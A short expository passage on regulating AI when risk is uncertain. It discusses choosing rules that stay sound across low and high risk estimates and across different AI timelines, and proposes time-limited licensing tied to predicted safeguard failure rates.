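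Regulators can depend less on the risk estimate by choosing rules that make sense for a wide range of risks. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Such policies should also meet the harder test of being good enough if the risk were high. *Quickly, There's No Time* applies similar reasoning to the timing of AI progress. It estimates a somewhat under 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and rejects both plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if such AI arrives later.

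A regulator could apply this by licensing a system for a limited period and a limited group of users, on condition that the developer can withdraw it quickly. The developer would also have to predict how often particular safeguards will fail during that period. If the safeguards failed much more often than predicted, the regulator would have a reason to refuse an extension without waiting for a catastrophe.
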